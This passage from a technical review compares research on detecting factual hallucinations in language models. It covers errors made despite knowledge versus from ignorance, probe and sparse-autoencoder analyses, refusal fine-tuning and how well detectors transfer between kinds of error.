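The categories still don't match, because Yu and colleagues did not test whether the model could give the right answer under another prompt or how much the wrong answer depended on the subject. Their criterion for retrieved knowledge is also easy to meet. The answer only has to rank among the top 320 tokens, or 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary, in one of 32 layers. If its rank in each layer were random and independent of the others, this would happen about 28% of the time. Some extraction errors may therefore involve facts that the model barely encodes.

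The evidence on uncertainty is conflicting. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, which would agree with the high entropy of UHs. But they report average entropies of 4.54 for enrichment errors and 4.76 for extraction errors, a small difference in the opposite direction.

### Errors on facts the model can state

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, come closer to studying errors made despite knowledge. They asked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 about the same fact in several ways and kept the facts it got right at least once and wrong at least once. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but when given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear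 from the biographical information.

Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the correct answer through the layers at the last token. At the layer before the final output where the answer ranked first most often, it did so in 78% of successful cases and 31% of failed ones, on average across relations. So in most failures, the model did not retrieve the answer, even though it could with a different prompt. In others, the correct answer became probable around layer 20 but later layers suppressed it, with MLPs near the end of the network contributing most.

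Wrong answers also developed differently from correct ones across the layers. Jiang and colleagues measured this with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that adds a trained adjustment for each layer. The probability of a correct answer stayed near zero in the early layers and rose steeply from the middle layers on. A wrong answer usually had some probability from the start and showed no such jump. A classifier that used only the probability of the model's own answer in each layer separated correct from wrong outputs with 88% accuracy, and with 82% to 88% accuracy for three other models.

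The errors that Jiang and colleagues studied differ from AHs, which may explain why their result seems to contradict the finding that AHs look like correct answers inside the model. An AH must depend strongly on the subject, whereas the errors in their data only have to concern a fact that the model gets right under some other prompt. In many of these errors, the model may have failed to connect the subject with what it had learned. Jiang and colleagues also found no significant link between the subject's popularity and the type of wrong output, whereas AHs are concentrated on popular subjects.

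The data may also make the task easier. In a sample of about 200 failures, only about half named a wrong entity, and the rest were uncertain or irrelevant replies. A classifier can get some of those replies right by detecting that the model is about to give no answer. The correct and wrong outputs also came from different wordings of a question, so the classifier could learn which wordings tend to fail. The 88% therefore doesn't show how well the method would separate confident false answers from correct ones under the same prompt.

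*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines how associations compete when a model makes such errors. In one example, the model has to choose between the musicians Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question mentions the label Warner Bros. Records, which fits both, and says that the person was not associated with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model chooses Clapton anyway. Tong and colleagues suggest that it associates the label more strongly with him than with Stewart.

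To test this idea, they used Hu and colleagues' questions about pairs of scientists and neutralised one keyword at a time by replacing its input vectors with an average vector. They then measured how much the model's preference between the two candidates changed. The average change was 0.45 for questions the model had answered wrongly and 0.50 for those it had answered correctly, so strong associations are just as common behind correct answers. Wrong and correct answers differed more in how often two keywords favoured opposite candidates, which happened in 19.3% of pairs for wrong answers and 13.7% for correct ones.

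Tong and colleagues also tested whether such associations come from training. They invented 50 pairs of people and trained three models further on facts about them, varying how often one of the facts appeared. The more often a person appeared with a fact in training, the more the model later preferred that person when the fact came up. The effect was large in Ministral-3 and small in Llama-3.2. These experiments measure the models' preferences rather than their hidden states, but they support Cheang and colleagues' argument that the same learned associations can produce both correct and false answers.

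### Features for known and unknown entities

A model that holds little information about a person could also represent this lack of knowledge directly. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such representations in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

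They analysed the hidden states with sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ

Each direction dⱼ is a possible feature, aⱼ is its activation, and b is a constant vector. Most activations are zero for any given text, which makes it easier to see what a feature responds to.

Ferrando and colleagues compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown entities. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. One was active on LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on Wilson Brown, an invented player, and on "20 Angry Men".

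Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether these features affect what the model does. Gemma's chat version, which its developers trained to decline some questions it cannot answer, normally refused to say when Wilson Brown was born. When they strengthened the known-entity feature, it made up an answer. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma model raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of entity. Strengthening the known-entity feature lowered them slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

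These changes were about twice the length of the hidden state, so they may push the model into states that it never reaches on its own. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by altering the weights so that the model could no longer write to the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the chat model does use the direction when it declines to answer.

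The features also affect the third step of recall. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that extract the subject's attributes attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the entity was known, and strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. This may explain UHs. If the model does not recognise the subject, its attention heads draw less information from it, and the answer depends mainly on the rest of the prompt. The LLaMA and Mistral models that Cheang and colleagues tested were base models, without the further training that teaches chat models to decline to answer, so they would usually guess.

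But a model can recognise an entity without knowing a particular fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues can class a film as known even if the model is wrong about its director. Gemma's answer of Roy Keane is probably a knowledge-absent error about a known entity, since the model very likely recognises Manchester United. A detector based on these features would be more likely to separate AHs from UHs than to separate knowledge-present from knowledge-absent errors, although Ferrando and colleagues did not sort errors in either way.

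They also searched for a feature that predicts errors more directly. In an older Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, they compared activations just before correct and wrong answers, excluding refusals. Without splitting errors by kind, the best feature separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature was active on passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

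## Whether the two kinds of error occupy separate regions of activation space

On average, unassociated hallucinations (UHs), which depend little on the subject of the question, have different activations from correct answers, while associated hallucinations (AHs) have similar ones. But a detector classifies individual answers, and groups with different averages can still overlap so much that it often confuses them.

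"Separate regions" can mean several things. A probe may distinguish one kind of error from correct answers but fail on the other kind. It may distinguish the two kinds of error from each other even if one of them is indistinguishable from correct answers. Two groups may form separate clusters, or they may overlap in almost every respect and differ only along one direction, which is enough for a linear probe to tell them apart.

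### Clusters and linear boundaries

Cheang and colleagues mapped LLaMA-3-8B's hidden states in two dimensions using t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar vectors close together. The hidden states came from the 25th layer, at the last token of the prompt. UHs formed their own cluster, while AHs were scattered among the correct answers.

Such maps distort distances, so they also calculated the silhouette coefficient. For each hidden state, it compares

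s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the state's average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. The coefficient is the average of s over all states. It is close to 1 for tight groups that lie far apart and close to 0 for groups that overlap.

In LLaMA, the silhouette coefficient was 0.397 for UHs and correct answers, so a state was roughly 40% closer to its own group than to the other. For AHs and correct answers it was 0.002, so states were hardly any closer to their own group than to the other. Mistral-7B-v0.3 gave similar values, 0.327 and −0.001.

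A linear probe can separate two groups of hidden states even when their silhouette is near 0. The silhouette depends on distances across all 4,096 entries of the hidden state, whereas the probe can use a single direction. Suppose that the states in both groups vary randomly in every entry with a standard deviation of 1, and that errors are shifted by 3 along one direction. Two states from the same group are then about √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90.51 apart, and two states from different groups are about √(2 × 4,096 + 3²) ≈ 90.56 apart. The silhouette is about 0.0005, but a probe that uses that direction has an AUROC of 0.98.

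The Davies-Bouldin index, which Cheang and colleagues also report, has the same limitation. It adds the average distance of each group's states from their centre and divides the sum by the distance between the centres, so lower values mean better separation. In LLaMA, it was 0.93 for UHs and 14.2 for AHs. In the made-up example, it would be about 43, three times the AH value, even though a probe could separate the groups almost perfectly.

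Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so neither measure can be converted into an AUROC. Finding out whether AHs differ from correct answers along some direction requires training a probe.

### Detecting each kind among correct answers

Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors for AHs and UHs. Each learned from 1,000 errors of one kind and 1,000 correct answers, and they tested it on 200 of each, repeating the procedure with five random splits of the data. They also tested a method that needs no access to the model's activations, in which the model answers each question five times at a temperature of 0.7 and the detector checks whether the answers agree in meaning. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

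| What the detector uses | UHs | AHs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the last token of the subject, from three layers | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token of the prompt, from the final layer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

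For Mistral, the paper gives conflicting values for some detectors. The probe at the subject, for example, has an AUROC of 0.81 on UHs in one place and 0.89 in another. The last-token probe's AUROCs are consistent, at 0.92 on UHs and 0.63 on AHs.

All of these methods detect UHs easily. Even popularity, which is measured without looking inside the model, reaches 0.87, and the best probe scores only 0.06 higher. A high score on UHs is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a representation of truth.

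On AHs, probability and popularity do no better than guessing, but the last-token probe is clearly above chance (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). The hidden state must therefore contain some information about AHs that the answer's probability does not.

The difference matters more when choosing a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token detector caught 87% of UHs and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. The detector trained on AHs caught 60% of AHs and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Raising its threshold to 0.9 reduced the false alarms to 23% but also reduced the share of AHs caught to 43%.

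The AUROC of 0.69 could understate how separable AHs are, because 2,000 training examples are few for a probe with 4,096 weights. If the shift in the made-up example is 1.5 instead of 3, the best possible direction gives an AUROC of 0.86. But a simple probe that takes its direction from the averages of 1,000 examples per group would score only about 0.69, because random variation in thousands of irrelevant entries moves its direction away from the best one. The loss is probably smaller for real hidden states, which vary mostly in far fewer directions. Training on more AHs would show how much the AUROC can rise.

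The way AHs are defined could have the opposite effect. By definition, blocking attention from the subject changes the model's prediction more for every AH than for the average correct answer. Suppose half of the correct answers fall below this average and the rest have the same distribution as AHs. A score that measured only this change would rank every AH above the lower half of correct answers and, on average, above half of the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.75, even though it contained no information about truth. Part of the probe's 0.69 may therefore come from detecting how strongly an answer depends on the subject. The same definition also makes UHs easier to detect, because they all fall below the average.

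### What a pooled score hides

Most evaluations report one score for all errors together. AHs made up 16% of LLaMA's errors and UHs 84%, so with the AUROCs of the last-token probes, the weighted average is

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89

This looks like a good detector, although it performs much worse on about one error in six.

The average also depends on which questions people ask. Among LLaMA's errors on the most popular subjects, 29% were AHs. With the same two AUROCs, the pooled score would be 0.86 for these subjects and 0.93 for the least popular ones, where nearly all errors were UHs. A detector could therefore appear better on one dataset than on another even if it detected each kind of error equally well on both.

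These figures only illustrate the effect of pooling, because they come from two separately trained probes, whereas a real detector has to use one set of weights for all errors. When Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on a mixture of AHs and UHs, AUROC on UHs fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8, and it was lower still on AHs. A single probe would therefore probably score below 0.89. Part of the decline on UHs may come from having fewer UHs to learn from, since the training set still contained 1,000 errors in total.

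### Telling knowledge-present and knowledge-absent errors apart

Simhi and colleagues trained one classifier to sort answers into correct answers, knowledge-present errors (HK+) and knowledge-absent errors (HK-), where chance accuracy is 33%. Accuracy on TriviaQA reached 60% to 70% with the Snowballing prompts, which contain three false answers, and was around 50% with the three milder kinds of prompt. Results on Natural Questions were similar. Accuracy was somewhat lower when the classifier used the separate outputs of the attention or MLP components, and about the same when the prompt contained five false answers instead of three.

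Three-way accuracy is hard to interpret because a classifier can reach 67% without being able to separate all three groups. It could recognise every HK- error and then guess between HK+ errors and correct answers, which would make it right on all of the first group and half of each of the other two. Likewise, a classifier that distinguishes HK- errors from everything else with 75% accuracy, and otherwise guesses, gets 50% overall:

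(0.75 + 0.375 + 0.375) / 3 = 0.50

The 50% for milder prompts could therefore mean that the classifier recognises errors made from ignorance reasonably well but can't tell errors made despite knowledge from correct answers.

For Snowballing, pairwise comparisons rule this out. Simhi and colleagues found an accuracy of at least 70% for each pair of groups in the 16th layer. They also trained a separate classifier on only HK+ and HK- errors. Its accuracy sometimes came close to 80% with Snowballing and stayed above the 50% chance level with the other prompts.

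The two kinds of error differ inside the model, but the difference may come from the questions rather than from how the model produced the wrong answers. The model can answer the HK+ questions under another prompt, so a classifier could separate the two kinds by detecting how familiar the question is, as the known-entity features in Gemma do. Running the classifier on correct answers could test this. If it grouped them with HK+ errors, it would be detecting familiarity.

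Even 80% accuracy would be of limited use for choosing a remedy, because HK- errors are much more common than HK+ errors. Llama-3.1-8B made 1,675 HK+ and 7,356 HK- errors on TriviaQA. A classifier that was right about 80% of each kind would correctly label 1,340 of the HK+ errors, but it would also label 1,471 of the HK- errors as HK+. If the model were given a better prompt for every error labeled HK+, more than half of those errors would concern facts that it doesn't seem to know.

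Cheang and colleagues did not train a classifier to tell AHs from UHs. Such a classifier would probably do well, because UHs cluster apart from correct answers and AHs lie among them.

### Why HK+ errors seem easier to detect than AHs

The two groups draw different conclusions about errors that involve knowledge. Simhi and colleagues find that probes distinguish HK+ errors from correct answers well above chance, and they recommend training detectors on these errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that AHs overlap too much with correct answers for detectors to be reliable.

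Part of the disagreement comes from how the papers report their results. With equal numbers of errors and correct answers, accuracy is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers not flagged. At a threshold of 0.5, the last-token detectors have an accuracy of 64% for AHs and 90% for UHs. Accuracy for HK+ errors is at least 70% with Snowballing prompts, which is closer to the figure for AHs than the one for UHs. HK+ errors may be harder to detect with milder prompts, since three-way accuracy was lower with them.

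Much of the remaining gap could come from the labels. HK+ errors that depend only weakly on the subject may resemble UHs and be easy to detect. The real share of such errors is unknown, but if a third of all HK+ errors were as easy to detect as UHs and the rest as hard as AHs, accuracy would be about 73%.

The studies also selected their correct answers differently. Simhi and colleagues kept only questions the model had answered correctly six times out of six, and then again under the new prompt. Cheang and colleagues accepted any correct completion, including ones the model might have got wrong on another attempt. A detector may separate errors more easily from answers the model knows well than from answers it gets right only some of the time.

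The prompts may also make the errors easier to separate. After three false answers, a model can continue the pattern with a fourth or break it by answering correctly, and a probe could learn to detect which it is doing. This would explain why three-way accuracy falls when the prompts contain no false answers. It can't be the whole explanation, because Simhi and colleagues found that probes trained on Snowballing prompts lost only about 5 percentage points on average on the Alice-Bob prompts, which tell a story about a weak student instead. AHs come from plain unfinished sentences, which have no such pattern to detect.

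The probes also differ in which token's activations they use. Those for HK+ errors mostly use the last token of the answer. After the model has written "John F. Kennedy", the activations there may reflect a mismatch between the name and what the model has learned about German chancellors. The last-token probe for AHs uses the end of the prompt, before there is an answer to compare. But Simhi and colleagues also trained probes to predict HK+ errors from the last token of the question, and report that these worked well too, so token position is unlikely to be the full explanation. The layer may matter more. Simhi and colleagues compared probes across all layers, while Cheang and colleagues used the last token only in the final layer, and the middle layers may contain more information about AHs.

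Finally, the questions about AHs ask only for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Trivia questions vary much more, so a probe can gain accuracy by learning which types of question the model tends to get wrong. For example, if a model often gets numbers wrong and rarely gets capitals wrong, the probe can flag numerical answers.

Given these differences, both results can be correct. Errors are hard to detect when the model draws on what it has learned about the subject in the same way as when it answers correctly. They do not seem especially hard to detect merely because the model can give the right answer under another prompt.

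### Errors made with high certainty despite knowledge

A related problem is that the model is confident in some HK+ errors, which may make them hard to detect. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues looked for such errors using three measures of certainty. The first is the probability of the answer's first token, and the second is the gap between that probability and the next highest. For the third, semantic entropy, they sampled several answers from the model and grouped them by meaning. Entropy is low, and certainty high, when most of the probability falls on one meaning.

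For each measure, they chose the threshold t that gave the smallest value of

(number of errors with certainty above t) + (number of correct answers with certainty below t)

using equal numbers of errors and correct answers. They counted HK+ errors above the threshold as high-certainty errors.

These made up between 9% and 43% of HK+ errors, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. For Mistral, the share by first-token probability was 18% on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions. The problem persisted in more advanced models. About 20% of HK+ errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral and at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions. Errors by Gemma-2-27B had slightly higher certainty than those by the 9-billion-parameter version.

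Some errors will exceed any certainty threshold that doesn't classify perfectly, so high-certainty errors could be noise. To test this, Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced these errors under seven groups of everyday prompts. On Natural Questions, the Jaccard similarity between groups averaged 26% to 41% for errors with a high first-token probability, compared with 5% to 14% for random sets of HK+ errors of the same size. Certain questions therefore tend to trigger confident errors repeatedly.

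Some of these may be correct answers that the exact-match check rejected for their wording, since the model could well give such answers confidently under many prompts. The researchers found few of them when they read a random sample of 40 from all the errors, but the share could be higher among the confident ones.

Simhi and colleagues then tested ways to stop the model from giving these answers. Methods that withhold an answer when the model is uncertain worked well on errors in general but much less well on high-certainty errors. This is almost inevitable, since the researchers had selected those errors for high certainty.

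The linear probe results are more informative. A probe that read the last token in the 15th layer did nearly as well on high-certainty errors as on others. When high-certainty errors made up 65% of the training data, it outperformed the other methods on such errors by 1 to 5 percentage points. The probe must therefore use more than the model's lack of confidence. The results for AHs support this conclusion, because the last-token probe reached an AUROC of 0.69 where the answer's probability did no better than chance.

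In both high-certainty HK+ errors and AHs, the model puts most of the probability on a few answers, so the two groups may overlap. But a model can also be confident for reasons that have little to do with the subject, such as when a common phrase usually ends in the same word.

### Errors that no rewording corrects

Kim and colleagues provide a further comparison. They evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When a model answered a question wrongly, they asked it again with paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings, and sorted the questions by what happened:

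- Semantic illusion (SI): the model answers correctly at least once.
- Expressed uncertainty (UNK): it never answers correctly, but says at least once that it doesn't know or isn't sure.
- Confabulation (CF): it never answers correctly and never expresses uncertainty.

UNK refers to uncertainty expressed in the model's output, though it is easy to misread as "unknown". Kim and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination. UNK and CF both resemble HK- in terms of knowledge. SI resembles HK+ but is broader, because a single correct answer is enough to meet its knowledge criterion.

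The labels depend heavily on whether the instructions allow for uncertainty. When the instructions only asked for an answer, 36% of wrongly answered questions were CFs and 2% were UNKs. When one of the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know", the figures were 4% and 32%. The share of SIs barely changed, from 62% to 64%. Most apparent confabulations were therefore questions to which the model would say "I don't know" if given the option.

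Seven of the 14 methods detect hallucinations by measuring uncertainty. They were given only the original question, whichever set of instructions the researchers used for labelling. With the answer-only labels, they missed 34% of CFs and 36% of SIs on average. This difference is negligible, since the miss rates of individual methods had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points.

With the other set of labels, they missed 50% of CFs, 36% of SIs and 31% of UNKs. The remaining CFs are the few questions that the model got wrong every time without ever expressing doubt, even when invited to. The 50% is only a rough estimate because this group is so small and the methods differ so much.

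Four of the seven methods use the model's internal states. As a group, they caught a larger share of CFs than of SIs, however many paraphrases Kim and colleagues used for labelling. This result fits the idea that errors from ignorance are easier to detect from activations than errors on facts the model can state. It is weaker evidence than a comparison of AUROCs, because the share of errors caught doesn't account for how many correct answers a method flags. The comparison between CFs and SIs is still fair, because each method applies the same threshold to both.

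The results for the remaining CFs suggest that not all errors from ignorance are easy to detect. The high scores on UHs come from errors in which the model spreads its probability over many answers. A model that has learned a falsehood or settled on one wrong guess may repeat that answer as confidently as a correct one, leaving little for uncertainty-based methods to detect.

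## Training a detector on one kind of error and testing it on the other

Cheang and colleagues measured the AUROCs for associated and unassociated hallucinations (AHs and UHs) using probes trained and tested on the same kind of error. These results show how well a probe can detect each kind when its training set contains plenty of examples, but not whether a probe trained only on errors made from ignorance would detect one made despite knowledge.

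### What a direct test involves

In a direct test, a researcher trains a probe to separate correct answers from errors of kind A and then freezes it. The next step is to measure how well the frozen probe separates correct answers from errors of kind B. The researcher then swaps the two kinds and repeats the procedure. Together with the ordinary tests within each kind, this gives four scores:

| | Tested on correct answers and HK+ errors | Tested on correct answers and HK- errors |
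|---|---|---|
| **Trained on correct answers and HK+ errors** | Baseline | Transfer |
| **Trained on correct answers and HK- errors** | Transfer | Baseline |

Freezing the probe means keeping its weights, layer, threshold and hidden-state normalisation fixed. A researcher who picks the layer that works best on kind B has used kind B for training. Both columns should use the same held-out correct answers, and no test question should appear in the training set. The prompts also have to match across the two kinds of error. If every HK- error followed a neutral prompt and every HK+ error followed a misleading one, a probe could score well or badly just by recognising the prompt.

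Neither Simhi and colleagues nor Cheang and colleagues trained a probe on one kind of error and tested it on the other.

The baselines are necessary because a low transfer score can simply mean that kind B is hard to detect. A simplified model shows how this works. Suppose that hidden states vary equally in all directions, with a standard deviation of 1. Let a be the vector from the average correct answer to the average error of kind A, and b the same for kind B. The best probe for kind A measures how far a state lies along a. Its AUROC on kind B is

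AUROC = Φ(‖b‖ cos θ / √2)

where θ is the angle between a and b, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. In this model, the AUROCs of 0.93 on UHs and 0.69 on AHs for LLaMA's last-token probes correspond to vectors with lengths of about 2.1 and 0.7. Transfer then depends on the angle as follows:

| cos θ | Probe trained on UHs, tested on AHs | Probe trained on AHs, tested on UHs |
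|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

In the second row, the angle is the same in both directions, and the probe trained on AHs scores much higher only because UHs are easier to detect. Each transfer score should therefore be compared with the score of a probe trained on the kind of error being tested.

The result in the last row could occur with AHs and UHs because of how Cheang and colleagues define them. A probe trained on UHs could learn to flag answers that depend little on the subject, but AHs by definition depend on it strongly. If a score that rises with this dependence has an AUROC of 0.75 on AHs, as in the earlier calculation, a probe whose score falls with it has an AUROC of 0.25 and would usually rate an AH as less likely to be false than a correct answer.

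For HK+ and HK- errors, the matrix could show what the probes detect. If they detect falsehood, a probe trained on one kind of error should catch the other kind about as well as a probe trained on that other kind. A probe trained on HK- errors might instead detect that the question is unfamiliar. It would then fail on HK+ errors, because both those errors and the correct answers come from questions the model had answered correctly six times out of six. A probe trained on HK+ errors might detect that the model is following a misleading prompt, and would then miss errors unrelated to the prompt.

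### Teaching a model to refuse

Cheang and colleagues did test transfer in both directions in another experiment, by training the language model itself to refuse questions. They took 1,000 UHs from LLaMA-3-8B and replaced the wrong answers with refusals in ten different wordings. They added 1,000 unchanged correct answers and trained one copy of the model on the combined set. They used QLoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices, here in all the attention and MLP modules. They trained a second copy the same way with AHs instead of UHs. The test sets contained 200 UHs, 200 AHs and 200 correct answers.

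After training on UHs, the model refused 82% of the UHs in the test set, 28% of the AHs (56 of 200) and 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly (59 of 200). It therefore treated AHs like correct answers. With samples of this size, the test could have missed a true difference of several percentage points in either direction between the last two rates, but their gap from the UH rate is far too large to be chance.

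After training on AHs, the model refused only 33% of the AHs and 23.5% of the UHs. It had hardly learned to refuse the kind of error it was trained on, so there was little to transfer. Cheang and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of AHs are too varied for the model to find a common pattern, while those of UHs lie close together.

Refusal training would also change the mix of errors that users see. If the model trained on UHs refused each group at the rates in the test, it would still give about 2,470 of LLaMA's 3,506 correct answers, 1,010 of its 1,406 AHs and 1,330 of its 7,381 UHs. Errors would fall from 71% to 49% of its answers, but AHs would rise from 16% to 43% of those errors. A second detector trained on UHs would then have far fewer errors left to detect.

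The experiment is only indirect evidence that a probe trained on UHs would also miss AHs, because training a model to refuse differs from training a probe in several ways.

Refusal training changes the computation that produces the model's hidden states, whereas a probe only reads them. The training can strengthen a faint distinction in the original model or blur a clear one. It also gives only one refusal rate for each group, which is like testing a probe at a single threshold. A probe might still rank AHs above correct answers on average, even if few AHs reached that threshold.

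Whether the model refuses also depends on how strongly it favours the answer it would otherwise give. A small push towards refusing can be enough before a UH, when the model is unsure of its answer, but may have no visible effect before an AH or a correct answer. AHs and correct answers could therefore have similar refusal rates partly because the model is confident in both, rather than because it has no information about which is wrong.

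Results on UHs suggest that the refusal-trained model does not use all the information that a probe can detect. The model caught slightly fewer UHs than the last-token probe did at a threshold of 0.5, and rejected almost four times as many correct answers. It may also fail to use some of the information about AHs.

### Adding AHs to a probe's training set

The experiment with mixed training data used actual probes. Their AUROC on UHs fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8 when Cheang and colleagues replaced some of the UHs with AHs. This could mean that learning to detect one kind of error makes a probe worse at detecting the other. But the test set also changed, and the probes were trained on fewer UHs.

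If the 0.8 were a score on the mixture, the change of test set alone could produce a drop of this size. With equal numbers of AHs and UHs, separate probes with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.93 would average 0.81, even though no probe had become worse at detecting UHs. Cheang and colleagues describe the drop as one on UHs, which would rule this out, but the two effects are easy to confuse when comparing scores from different test sets.

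If the drop is on UHs alone, it must come from training. One possible cause is that AHs pull the probe away from the best direction for UHs. This effect is small in the simplified model. If the two kinds of error shift hidden states in perpendicular directions and each make up half of the training errors, the AUROC on UHs falls only from 0.93 to 0.92, because the UH shift is three times as long and dominates the average.

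Having fewer UHs to learn from could matter more. Suppose again that the entries of the hidden state vary independently and that a simple probe takes its direction from the group averages. Replacing half of the UHs halves their contribution to the difference between the averages but leaves the random variation in that difference unchanged. This alone would lower the AUROC on UHs from 0.93 to about 0.83. The effect is probably smaller for real hidden states, but a drop to 0.8 doesn't prove that the two kinds conflict.

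To separate these causes, researchers would have to test every probe on the same UHs and AHs. They would need one probe trained on 1,000 UHs, one on 500 UHs and 500 AHs, and one on 500 UHs alone. Comparing the first two would show the total effect of mixing, and comparing the first and third would show how much of it comes from having fewer UHs.

The same comparison would show how much training on both kinds of error improves detection. A developer might accept a lower score on UHs if adding AHs to the training set made the probe much better at detecting AHs. Measuring that improvement requires the AH score of a probe trained only on UHs, which is one of the scores missing from the matrix.

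### Known facts about new subjects

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong and colleagues trained several detectors on ScientistQA, Hu and colleagues' questions about pairs of similar scientists, using the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1. They then froze the detectors and tested them on questions in the same format about athletes, musicians and buildings.

They compared three detectors that read the model's activations:

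- A probe in the style of Aiersilan (2026), which reads the 14th layer at the last token of the answer.
- SAPLMA, the small non-linear network that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023.
- ICR Probe, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It tracks how the hidden state changes from layer to layer instead of reading it at a single layer.

The fourth detector is Tong and colleagues' own and builds on their idea that errors arise when associations compete. It first measures how strongly the model prefers its answer, c, to the other candidate, o:

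m(x) = ℓ(c | x) − ℓ(o | x)

Here x is the prompt and ℓ is the average log-probability per token of a candidate's name. The detector then splits the prompt into two-word pieces and neutralises them one at a time, as Tong and colleagues did with keywords. The effect of a piece s is

u(s) = m(x) − m(x without s)

A positive value means the piece supported the model's answer. The detector deletes the piece with the largest effect, positive or negative, then measures the effects of the remaining pieces again.

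In one of their examples, the model wrongly chose Peter Higgs over Stephen Hawking by a margin of 0.67. After they removed a phrase about an honorary doctorate, the model chose Hawking by 0.33. In another, it correctly chose Shinya Yamanaka by 1.63. Removing the most influential phrase reduced this margin to 0.01, which left the two candidates nearly tied but did not change the answer. Tong and colleagues expect this difference between wrong and correct answers to be clearest when the model knows the relevant facts, because it can then recover the right answer once the misleading phrase is gone.

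They trained each detector on two sets of questions. The first contained 1,084 questions for which a separate test had indicated that the model knew the relevant facts. It had answered 623 of them correctly and 461 wrongly. The second was the full set of 2,894 questions, whether or not the model knew the facts. The test set contained 849 questions, 316 about athletes, 264 about musicians and 269 about buildings, and included only questions for which the model knew both candidates. It had answered 686 correctly and 163 wrongly. Nobody adjusted the detectors after training. These are their AUROCs:

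| Detector | Scientists, known facts | New subjects, after training on known facts | New subjects, after training on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword perturbation | 0.910 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| Aiersilan-style probe | 0.730 | 0.677 | 0.598 |
| SAPLMA | 0.671 | 0.606 | 0.610 |
| ICR Probe | 0.573 | 0.471 | 0.444 |

The first column gives the scores on scientists who did not appear in training, from a slightly different set of 1,077 questions. The three activation-based detectors already scored poorly there, so the transfer cannot explain most of their poor performance on the new subjects. Their scores fell by 5 to 10 points on the new subjects, while the perturbation method's score did not fall.

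With 163 errors and 686 correct answers, a detector that scores at random would land between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of tests. ICR Probe's score of 0.471 is within this range, so it does not show that the probe reliably ranked errors the wrong way round. The score of 0.444 is just below this range. A second experiment used the 1,077 questions for training and 477 questions about the new subjects for testing. ICR Probe scored 0.563, the Aiersilan-style probe 0.753 and SAPLMA 0.612. The perturbation method again scored 0.931, though on different questions.

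The perturbation method also reads activations, so the gap between the methods does not show that activations contain little information about such errors. Of the 127 numbers its final classifier receives, 80 come from hidden states and 47 from the model's preferences between the candidates. Tong and colleagues also trained a classifier only on hidden states recorded without any perturbation, including those for both candidate names. On the new subjects, it reached 0.854 for Llama, but 0.695 for Mistral and 0.627 for Qwen. For Llama at least, the hidden states contain much more usable information than the three published detectors extracted.

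The perturbation method benefits from access to both candidates, which a detector would often lack in ordinary use. When Tong and colleagues removed everything related to the other candidate, the method's AUROC on known facts about scientists fell from 0.902 to 0.866 for Llama and from 0.861 to 0.758 for Qwen. They did not report the same comparison for the new subjects. The method is also slower than a probe because the model has to process dozens of altered prompts. It took about 2.7 seconds per question on a data-centre graphics card.

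### Whether this crosses from one kind to the other

When Tong and colleagues trained on known facts, the model made most of both the training and the test errors despite having the relevant knowledge. The result therefore concerns a change of subject within one broad kind of error. These errors are also not quite HK+ errors, because knowledge here means knowing the facts that decide between the two candidates.

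The full training set is more useful here because it adds errors made from ignorance. To estimate how many, Tong and colleagues tested the model's knowledge again and sampled six more answers to each question it had answered wrongly. They counted an error as a knowledge deficit if the model showed no clear preference between the right and wrong facts. Knowledge deficits made up 43% of errors in the full set and 15% in the set of known facts. Errors that persisted although the model clearly preferred the right facts made up 35% in the full set and 57% in the set of known facts.

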